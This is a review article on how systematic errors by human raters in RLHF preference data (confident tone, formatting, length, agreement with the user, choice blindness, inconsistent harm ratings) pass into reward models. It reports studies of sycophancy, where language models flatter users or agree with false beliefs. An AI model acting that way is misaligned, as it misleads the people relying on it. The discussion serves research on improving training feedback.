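# Modelling systematic errors of human raters in preference and feedback data

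## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it because nobody has managed to write a formula for what makes one answer to an open question better than another, whereas most people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as an important technical tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. People who judge AI outputs for training or evaluation are called raters (also labellers or annotators).

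Some rater errors are random and average out over enough judgements, but others are systematic. If most raters take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, hiring ten thousand more will only give a more precise measurement of the same wrong answer. Psychologists have spent decades cataloguing such biases, and their findings might be used to predict which labels are wrong and correct them. Whether this can work depends first on how a reward model learns from human judgements.

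### Collecting a comparison

A language model first learns to predict text, then goes through instruction tuning, in which it trains on example answers until it responds to requests in the expected form. Raters typically come in after that. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt, and a rater reads both and picks one. This choice is called a preference comparison. The responses preferably come from a recent version of the model in training. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that different models write in different patterns, and that comparisons drawn from a closely related model serve the training better. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering, the tendency of air molecules to scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour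 to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff".

Raters often report more than a bare choice. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, an even number that rules out ties, but reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training. Lambert notes that others have done the same. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength of the preference as an extra term in the training formula, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. The reward model therefore usually receives one bit per pair, which records which response the rater preferred but not why. The preferred response isn't necessarily good, since both may be wrong and one of them less so.

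Developers buy comparisons from data vendors. The two sides agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. Lambert treats a six-week contract of around $500,000 as a smaller one. Very little of this data is public. As of 2026, he writes, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and nobody outside the companies knows how the latest models mix human judgements with those made by other AI systems. Outsiders who study rater error therefore work mostly with research datasets and have to guess how closely these resemble the data the companies buy.

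### Fitting scores to the choices

A reward model is a model trained on preference comparisons to give each response a score. The usual construction takes a language model and adds a final layer that outputs a single number. Raters never supply such numbers, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. With a parameter for the rater's reliability, it reads:

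P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater chooses response A over response B, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the rater's choices follow the difference in scores. The formula is equivalent to setting the log-odds of choosing A, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of P(A over B) to P(B over A), equal to β times r(A) − r(B).

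Suppose the Rayleigh answer has a score of 2 and the vague answer a score of 1. With β = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, which means that about 73 in 100 raters choose the better answer. With β = 3 the figure is 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5, which means the rater chooses at random. Lambert writes the formula without β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. This doesn't restrict training, because the scores can take any scale, and doubling every score has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling β.

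As long as β is above zero, the formula always gives the better response a more than even chance of being chosen. A low β describes a careless or tired rater, but no positive β describes a rater who reliably prefers the worse of two responses because something about it misleads them. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and this is one case where the approximation can fail.

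For each pair, the reward model scores both responses, and the training program computes a loss, −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))), which is small when the chosen response has the higher score and large when it does not. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first response and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The program then adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. If many raters judge the same pair, the scores settle where the predicted share of votes matches the actual share. A large dataset mostly contains different pairs, so the model averages over similar pairs instead. If raters lean towards long responses in thousands of pairs, the model learns that leaning as it would any other pattern.

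The score then trains the language model. The model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the language model in training, x a prompt, y the response that π writes to it, and E the average over many such pairs. KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far π has drifted from π₀, the model as it stood before this stage, and λ sets the price of drifting. (Lambert writes this price as β too, but it has nothing to do with the rationality parameter.) The drift penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy for what people want. During this stage no rater needs to look at the new responses; the reward model stands in for them. So a mistake that raters made on old responses turns into a target for new ones. If length raised the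 score in the comparisons, writing longer answers is a way to earn more reward, and Lambert lists verbosity among several rater biases that can pass into the finished model.

### What a split vote can mean

In a second pair, response A is short and response B is longer and more detailed. Of 100 raters, 62 choose B. With β = 1, the reward model fitted to these choices scores B about half a point higher than A. At least three quite different situations could produce this result.

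Perhaps B really is half a point better and 38 people made mistakes because they skimmed, got tired or clicked the wrong box. Such mistakes are random errors. They have no consistent direction, so averaging many independent judgements cancels them out.

A may instead be better by a full point, because B contains a false claim that few raters check, while B's length makes it look a point and a half better than it is. On balance, raters again favour B by half a point. This error is systematic, meaning that it points in a consistent direction and averaging does not remove it.

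The raters may also have made no mistakes. Perhaps 62 of them like detail, 38 like brevity, and each chose correctly for themselves. It would then be inaccurate to call the 38 wrong, and a single score for everyone cannot represent both groups.

Adding raters makes the majority verdict more reliable when their errors are random. When the errors are systematic, it makes the wrong verdict more certain. When raters want different things, a bigger panel gives a more accurate estimate of the share who prefer each response, but that share doesn't show which response is better.

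The arithmetic for the first two situations goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, apply it to AI training and point out that a majority vote can turn weakly good judgement into strong judgement, and weakly bad judgement into worse. Suppose each of 101 raters independently has a 0.6 chance of picking the better response. The majority then picks it about 98% of the time. If the chance is 0.4 instead, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Independence doesn't prevent this, because raters can tend to err in the same direction even when none of them copies anyone.

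| Chance that one rater is right | 1 rater | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every pair | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.4 on every pair | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.9 on half the pairs, 0.3 on the other half | 60% | 59% | 54% | 50% |

*How often the majority picks the better response.*

In the bottom row, a single rater is right 60% of the time on average, as in the top row, but pooling raters makes the labels worse. The panel becomes nearly perfect on the pairs it already found easy and nearly always wrong on the misleading ones. Average accuracy above one half therefore doesn't guarantee that more raters will improve the labels, because that also depends on whether errors are concentrated on particular pairs.

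*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight sets of safety-related questions with reference answers. Working without AI help, committees of three were right on 62.5% of the questions. In one set of factual questions, data left over from an earlier round gave some committees about seven votes per question, while the committees they were compared with had about three. The larger committees looked better purely because more people had voted, so the team removed the old data. Evidently, a good part of the error on those questions was random enough to cancel. An overall figure like 62.5%, though, could belong to either the top or the bottom row of the table.

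Apart from averaging, people usually correct bad judgement by acting on it and seeing what happens. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on handing alignment research over to AI systems, discusses tasks on which human judgement of an output is systematically flawed. It notes that whole scientific fields have resisted well-supported ideas, and that science progressed anyway because later work exposed the errors. This kind of correction works only if people can survive the mistake and notice it. If an over-optimistic safety assessment leads a company to deploy a misaligned system, the correction may come too late.

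### Biases, norms and heuristics

Psychologists call systematic errors of judgement cognitive biases. These errors are departures from a stated norm, the standard for calling a judgement right or wrong. The norm may be a rule of logic or probability or, for a rater checking facts, an expert's verdict.

The usual explanation of biases is that people rely on heuristics, simple rules of judgement that use only part of the available information. According to the conventional account summarised in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), these fast, automatic rules trade accuracy for efficiency, so their answers are often adaptive but systematically biased. For instance, people attend more to bad news than to good, and believe it more readily, because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic.

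Ecological rationality is the view that whether a heuristic is good depends on the environment where someone uses it. For example, a hurried rater can sensibly prefer longer answers if they are usually better in that batch, but the same rule works poorly if the model has learned to pad its answers. Psychologists can therefore agree about what raters do and still disagree about whether it is an error, so anyone who wants to correct a label must first justify the standard they are judging it by.

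### The proposal to correct the labels

Researchers have called for these errors to be studied since at least 2019. Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that if people answered every question about their values reliably, the only uncertainties left in training on those answers would be about machine learning. People are less reliable than that because they have cognitive and ethical biases and lack specialist knowledge. Some questions also take more thought than a person can give them, and the right answers to others depend on the customs of a particular community. These human uncertainties are empirical, so Irving and Askell called on social scientists to run experiments, including some in which people play the part of the AI systems.

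Irving and Askell also defined the right answer as the one a person would give after having their biases pointed out, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. In principle, the definition separates errors from values, because such reflection would remove errors but, Irving and Askell expect, leave some disagreements. No one can run this test on working raters. They also cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the errors may not reveal a set of true preferences.

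The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since made systematic human error a topic in its research agenda. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda traces such error to raters' idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It assumes that each output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time. This assumption is useful because it gives "error" a definite meaning and excludes matters of taste. Most of the proposed remedies change how judgements are gathered or combined. Raters might discuss a case before voting or take longer over it, and developers might pool their votes or give more weight to confident ones. The arithmetic above limits how much pooling can help. Weighting by confidence helps only if raters are more confident when they are right, which is least likely on the pairs that mislead them.

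Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, at AISI and elsewhere, also make the broader case in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, listing "biased and context-sensitive judgement" separately from "plural and contested values". That distinction is right, though the tally of 62 to 38 shows how hard it is to apply. An overlapping group comes closest to explicitly asking for a correction in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for the 2026 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. They write that distortions known from decades of research contaminate the feedback used to train production systems, that this research has rarely been applied to judgements of open-ended text, and that someone should work out how to "interpret and correct for biases in human feedback". For those distortions they cite both Daniel Kahneman,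 known for cataloguing biases, and Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic of treating those biases as errors.

The simplest version of the proposal is to take a bias from the psychology literature, use it to predict which labels are wrong, and correct them. For this to work, the labels must contain the error, and the bias must be stable enough to carry over from a psychology experiment to comparisons of chatbot answers, and from the experiment's participants to the hired raters. Correcting the labels also requires a defensible norm for what counts as an error, information that separates mistakes from preferences, and a rule for how far to move each label.

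For the pair with the long response, the correct label depends on these conditions. The votes put B ahead by half a point. If raters overrate length by 1.5 points, the corrected scores put A ahead by one point and the label should flip, but if they overrate it by 0.3, B is still ahead and the label should stay. If the 62 raters simply like the extra detail, any subtraction replaces their preference with the developer's.

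## Systematic errors measured in feedback data

Correcting labels only makes sense if they contain systematic errors. Researchers have found two kinds of possible systematic error. Response-linked errors depend on features of the response, such as its length, formatting, confident tone or agreement with the user. Elicitation effects are changes in judgement caused by how the question is asked, including its wording and the page layout. A developer can remove an elicitation effect by asking differently, but that may not help a rater who trusts confident text, because that text is part of what they have to judge.

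Most studies of feedback data show only that some feature, such as response length, influenced raters' choices. If raters pick the longer response in 60% of pairs, it may have been the better one in those pairs. To show an error, researchers need a standard other than the raters' own votes, such as a fact-check, and evidence that raters depart from it more often when the feature is present. Attributing the error to a bias described in the psychology literature requires a further test, because different mechanisms can produce the same wrong label.

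### Confident tone

The clearest evidence of an actual error concerns confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to write like an authority on the topic, like someone cautious and unfamiliar with it, in simple words, or in technical language. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, judged 1,500 outputs. One group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, another marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex it sounded.

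Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Compared with these checks, the crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

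This is an error and not just an influence, because whether a summary contains a false claim doesn't depend on the rater's taste. However, the instructions changed more than the tone. Assertive outputs also sounded more complex, and the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the main analysis excludes refusals. The people who checked the facts also designed the study, and they describe their ratings as not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers saw two outputs at a time but scored each one separately, so the result doesn't show how often a confident tone would lead raters to choose the wrong output in a preference comparison.

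The pattern resembles the confidence heuristic from psychology, in which people take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Hosking and colleagues link it to linguistic research on how style and tone affect judgements of a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness, but they did not test why the pattern occurred. Raters may have trusted the tone, read confident text less carefully, or found its mistakes harder to spot. Warning raters about tone would help with the first problem but do little about the other two.

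An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 outputs, produced something like a halo effect, where a general impression influences judgements of particular qualities. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly gave the misplaced answer a lower score than the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions. Whether an answer is true doesn't depend on the prompt it appears under, and the instructions told raters to judge facts without regard to the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then assumed the answer had other faults, but they didn't test this either.

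That experiment also compared the overall scores with the marked errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller weight. It's harder to call this a mistake, because the raters who gave overall scores could use whatever criteria they thought important. They may have failed to notice the false claims, or noticed them and cared more about getting an answer.

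### Preferences in large datasets

The experiments above used outputs that researchers had made for the purpose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) searched seven existing preference datasets for patterns, without choosing the features in advance. The method represents the content of each response as a list of numbers and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complicated data into simpler parts, then describes each difference with about four features from a set of 32. A language model writes a plain description of each feature, such as "uses Markdown-style formatting", based on pairs where that feature is strong. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when the difference in word count is held constant.

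Four of the datasets come up repeatedly in this research:

- HH-RLHF is an early public dataset from Anthropic, in which crowdworkers compare a chatbot's replies.
- Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where visitors ask their own questions and vote between two models' answers.
- PRISM contains ratings of conversations, many of them about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion.
- Community Alignment contains comparisons by people in five countries, and its makers designed it to study differences in values.

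The results on formatting mostly agree. Headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points in Arena. In Community Alignment, according to the 2025 version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. The results on confident tone are mixed. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points in a dataset of Reddit posts. In PRISM, however, asserting a definitive opinion lowered it by 8 points. The raters need not be contradicting each other, since someone might reasonably want a firm answer about a broken boiler and a balanced one about abortion. Results on humor also differed, with jokes helping a response on Reddit and in Arena but hurting it in HH-RLHF.

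None of these figures can establish an error, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, and so left no answer key to compare the votes with. They also warn that the features may not have caused the choices. In Community Alignment, for example, the chance of winning was 34 points lower for responses that mentioned environmental sustainability. When the researchers read those responses, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts, so the raters had voted against padding. A bias against environmentalism is also less likely because three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

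A reward model trained on these votes might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it. The same could happen with uncertainty in HH-RLHF. The raters may have been right to reject the hedging answers as less helpful, but a reward model could learn from those labels to mark down any admission of doubt. So a reward model can end up with a systematic error even when every label it learned from was correct.

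The formatting result resembles findings on processing fluency, where people think better of material that is easy to read, but the analysis does not test whether fluency explains the result. Some of the preference also looks like taste. When Movva and colleagues estimated the effect separately for individual raters in Community Alignment, the raters differed more over paragraphs versus lists than over any other feature.

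#### Length

Length is probably the best-known preference in this field, but these datasets provide little evidence of how large it is. Movva and colleagues hold length constant because earlier work had established that it matters. They report that length-like features reappear among the preferences when they remove this control.

Reward models can favour long responses even when their training labels carry no trace of the raters' preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and found a weak correlation of 0.16 between a response's length and its score. Wu also trained models after randomly swapping half of the labels, which makes every label a coin flip and erases whatever the raters preferred. The scores from those models still tended to rise with length, with a correlation of 0.15 on the same measure and a rank correlation of 0.39. Some of the link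 between length and reward must therefore come from the model or its training, and correcting the labels wouldn't remove it.

A clean estimate of how much raters like length would not show whether they like it too much. To find that out, researchers would need pairs where they independently know the quality of both responses and where the longer response is sometimes worse.

#### Refusals

The strongest preference in Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that many of these responses correctly refused toxic requests, while the winning response often supplied unsafe material. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the relabelled data. This raised accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing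 would give 25%). Performance on the other questions stayed about the same.

The correction worked, but it may not have corrected a mistake. Visitors to Arena asked for something and voted for the model that provided it. Those votes were wrong under the developer's safety policy, though right by the voters' own standards. There are still good reasons to reverse a vote when the request is harmful, but those reasons concern harm to others, not cognitive bias in the voter.

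### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. A common explanation is that raters reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested this on 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful responses.

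This shows at most an influence, not necessarily an error, because Sharma and colleagues did not separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. A response that agrees with a correct belief should be preferred.

In a second experiment, each comparison had a right answer. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and prepared two replies to each, one that persuasively agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Choosing the false reply is clearly a mistake, but it may have little to do with a liking for agreement, because the crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. They were trying to tell a true explanation from a convincing false one, and some were fooled.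 The researchers also used a preference model to pick the best false reply from 4,096 attempts, which made the false replies unusually persuasive, so ordinary training data would contain easier cases.

The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, had the same weakness on the same material. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false reply to the helpful correction 45% of the time.

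#### When the user is wrong

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated valid user claims from invalid ones, which the earlier analysis had not done. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and scored each response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit agreement). The agreement gap is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

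| Agreement gap, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Selected results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues.*

The preference for agreement is modest. In many pairs the two responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

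Only the bottom row of the table, which covers invalid claims, comes close to measuring an error. Raters were mostly right to prefer agreement with valid factual claims, and for contested claims it's hard to say which response was right. For invalid claims, the direction of the effect differs across the three datasets. Arena voters leaned strongly towards the response that agreed with the user, while raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly against it.

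One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so a response that agrees with the user agrees with the rater. This would resemble confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing beliefs, though the study did not test for it. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment's task centred on values. The datasets also differ in their prompts, their raters and the models that wrote the responses, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. The standard Bhattacharjee and colleagues used is also debatable, because the grader had to decide which moral claims were invalid. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, so it applied their standard well, but other people might not share that standard.

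The gap doesn't change consistently with the stakes of the conversation either. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

These results rule out the simplest way to correct the labels, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every response that agrees with the user. That would penalize responses that rightly confirmed a true claim, and in Community Alignment it would correct for a mistake that raters don't make on average. A usable correction would have to depend on whether the user was right, but a developer who knew that for every pair would hardly need raters to judge it.

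### Choices that raters fail to recognise

The suspected causes so far have been features of the response. Elicitation effects raise a different worry, that a rater may have no settled preference until someone asks for one. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had rejected. This is called choice blindness.

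Wu repeated the swap experiment with AI responses. Fifty people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, participants had to justify their choice on a new page that displayed the chosen response. Four of the ten pages instead displayed the rejected response, labelled as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant had preferred an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet.

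The swap took place after the participant had chosen, so the label that would have gone into a training set was still the participant's real choice, and the 91% figure doesn't show that any label was wrong. Wu's result suggests that people may hold such preferences only weakly and might choose differently if asked again, but Wu did not ask them again and lists this among the tests still to do.

Not everyone who stayed silent accepted the substitute. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the justification matched the response the participant had originally chosen. In 21% it drew on the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match with either. Nine participants who had objected to none of the swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed and said nothing. The page also displayed only one response, whereas professional rating tools often keep both in view.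 Wu gives a margin of error of 86% to 94%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger, because this range treats the 200 swaps as independent and all 18 objections came from 11 people.

Unlike the studies of tone and agreement, this one tested a catalogued phenomenon directly, by recreating the procedure that defines it. It mainly undermines a safeguard that a developer might use to catch mistakes, which is asking raters to justify their choices or review them later. If people readily defend a choice they didn't make, a sensible-sounding justification is weak evidence that the label is right.

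#### How many wrong labels a reward model absorbs

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of about 160,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu measured the strength of the signal by the average margin, which is how far the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one on separate test pairs. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong for a model with 2 billion.

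Meanwhile the small model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it ranked the chosen response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model, in which random swaps act much like a lower rationality parameter β. They shrink the differences between scores without reversing their order, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. For example, if 80% of raters prefer response A, randomly swapping 30% of the labels leaves A with 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of the votes. The log-odds, which equal the difference in scores, drop from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still scores higher.

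For the same reason, the halving points are of little use for judging the effect of systematic errors, which are concentrated on particular pairs and can reverse the majority on them. Wu found some evidence of this. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were closest according to a model nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the clearest winner left it largely intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely on close pairs, but the evidence for this comes from AI judges, which accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their preference was weak.

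Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. The more labels Wu swapped, the less this selection improved the answers, and with half of them swapped it was no better than picking at random. Yet the scores that the corrupted models gave their own picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working. Wu measured real quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment shows the damage from added random errors but can't detect systematic errors already in HH-RLHF, which would have counted as quality.

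### Inconsistent ratings of harm

Repeated questions show unstable judgements more directly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases in PRISM where the same person had rated an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was a friendly greeting and an offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This looks like what political scientists call a non-attitude, an answer given without any real opinion behind it.

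It isn't clear how common such cases are. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeats in detail, but they chose only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. For pairs of similar items in PRISM, they report an inconsistent share of 20% in their main table and 55% in a robustness check on a much larger pool.

A rater whose scores vary widely for no reason adds only random error, but wording may also push many raters in the same direction, which is more troubling. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that, in their judgement, made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

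The mean harm scores barely differed within two of the three pairs of prompts. For two prompts about executives at Goldman Sachs, the mean was 6.2 in both versions. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, the means were 48.2 and 49.3, even though more than a fifth of raters had changed their score by over 30 points. In both pairs the individual changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors do. Only the third pair showed a clear shift in one direction. A request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms averaged 79.6, and a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 64.7.

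A gap of 15 points for the same request would be a framing effect, a change in judgement that comes from wording alone. It counts as an error only if the requests really are the same, and a single researcher made that judgement. One suitable pair isn't enough evidence to predict which wordings would raise or lower a harm score.

#### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues report that in 18.6% of cases, leaving out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average, so leaving out the others makes the panel stricter.

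The result comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. The appendix gives counts instead of a percentage. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. The researchers do not explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. They also did not compare the filtered panels with panels from a randomly chosen half, so it is hard to tell how many verdicts would have changed anyway in such small groups.

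A deeper problem is that the definition of inconsistency can confuse careful discrimination with careless scoring. Each rater's inconsistency is the variation in their scores within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variation expected in a random selection of their scores. But a theme can contain both mild and dangerous prompts. A rater who gives the mild ones 10 and the dangerous ones 95 will look inconsistent, while one who gives everything in the theme 80 will look very consistent. This might also help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, since treating a whole theme as dangerous lowers the variation within it.

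The study shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict. It doesn't show that the stricter verdicts are more accurate, because PluriHarms has no reference answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering by this measure produces a better reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it when hiring.

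### The condition of the rater

A rater's state while working could also affect the labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long exposure to stressful work may change which responses people reward. Their model lets the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the rater's state and averages the resulting choices over all the states in which people work.

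Errors caused by raters' conditions could persist even in a large panel. Suppose rested raters choose response A 60% of the time and distressed raters choose it 30% of the time. If half of the judgements come from distressed raters, A gets 45% of the votes, however many raters there are. Improving the conditions would change the result, which distinguishes this error from one that depends on the response.

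The numbers in this example are invented because no measured ones are available. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their paper as a hypothesis and a framework for auditing it. They set out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but do not report any effect on raters' choices. They propose looking in finished models for an unusually intense style of emotional validation, which may be a trace of strained raters, but concede that they have not yet shown it can be measured reliably. Most of the public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, where people read harmful material all day, and there is much less about people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets also seldom record how long a rater had been working or what they had read beforehand, so a direct test would probably need records that only AI companies and their data vendors have.

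## Whether a bias found in one task appears in another

A developer rarely has an answer key for the pairs that raters judge, but might use psychologists' measurements of many biases in other tasks. However, a bias may not appear again when other researchers repeat the experiment with the same materials. If it does, it may vanish when the wording or the subject changes. Even if it survives such changes, its size may be unpredictable in a task where nobody has measured it.

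Correcting labels requires predicting how large the bias is, because knowing only that raters tend to give length too much weight isn't enough to tell whether a label should flip. The evidence below concerns averages over many people, not whether the same person stays biased from one task to the next.

### Repeating the same experiment

Two of the best-known biases are anchoring and framing. In anchoring, a number that people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. In the standard demonstration of framing, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second version describes the same outcomes as deaths, so that either 400 people die for certain or there is a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. More people choose the certain option in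 the first version.

In the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated these and other experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of which were American. Every site used the same computer-based materials, translated where necessary. They report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A d of 0.60 roughly corresponds to 64% of one group and 36% of the other choosing the certain programme.

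| Effect | Average size (d) | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction | Variation between samples beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: births per day in the US | 2.42 | 100% | 40% |
| Anchoring: height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 100% | 75% |
| Anchoring: population of Chicago | 1.79 | 100% | 91% |
| Anchoring: distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 100% | 64% |
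| Gain or loss framing | 0.60 | 86% | 0% |
| Quotation attributed to a liked or disliked person | 0.32 | 47% | 52% |
| Sunk costs | 0.27 | 50% | 9% |
| Picture of banknotes behind the questions | −0.02 | 3% | 0% |

*Selected results from Klein and colleagues.*

Anchoring appeared in every sample, though its strength varied. Klein and colleagues suggest that some groups knew more about Everest or Chicago, so the anchor would have influenced them less. If so, an anchoring effect measured on crowdworkers would overstate the effect on expert raters. The framing effect was about half its original size of 1.13, and it varied between samples no more than chance would produce. Sunk costs, meaning money already spent that makes people persist with a bad choice, had a small effect that many individual samples were too small to detect. Showing people banknotes had no effect on their support for the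 existing social system, although the original experiment had found a large one (0.80).

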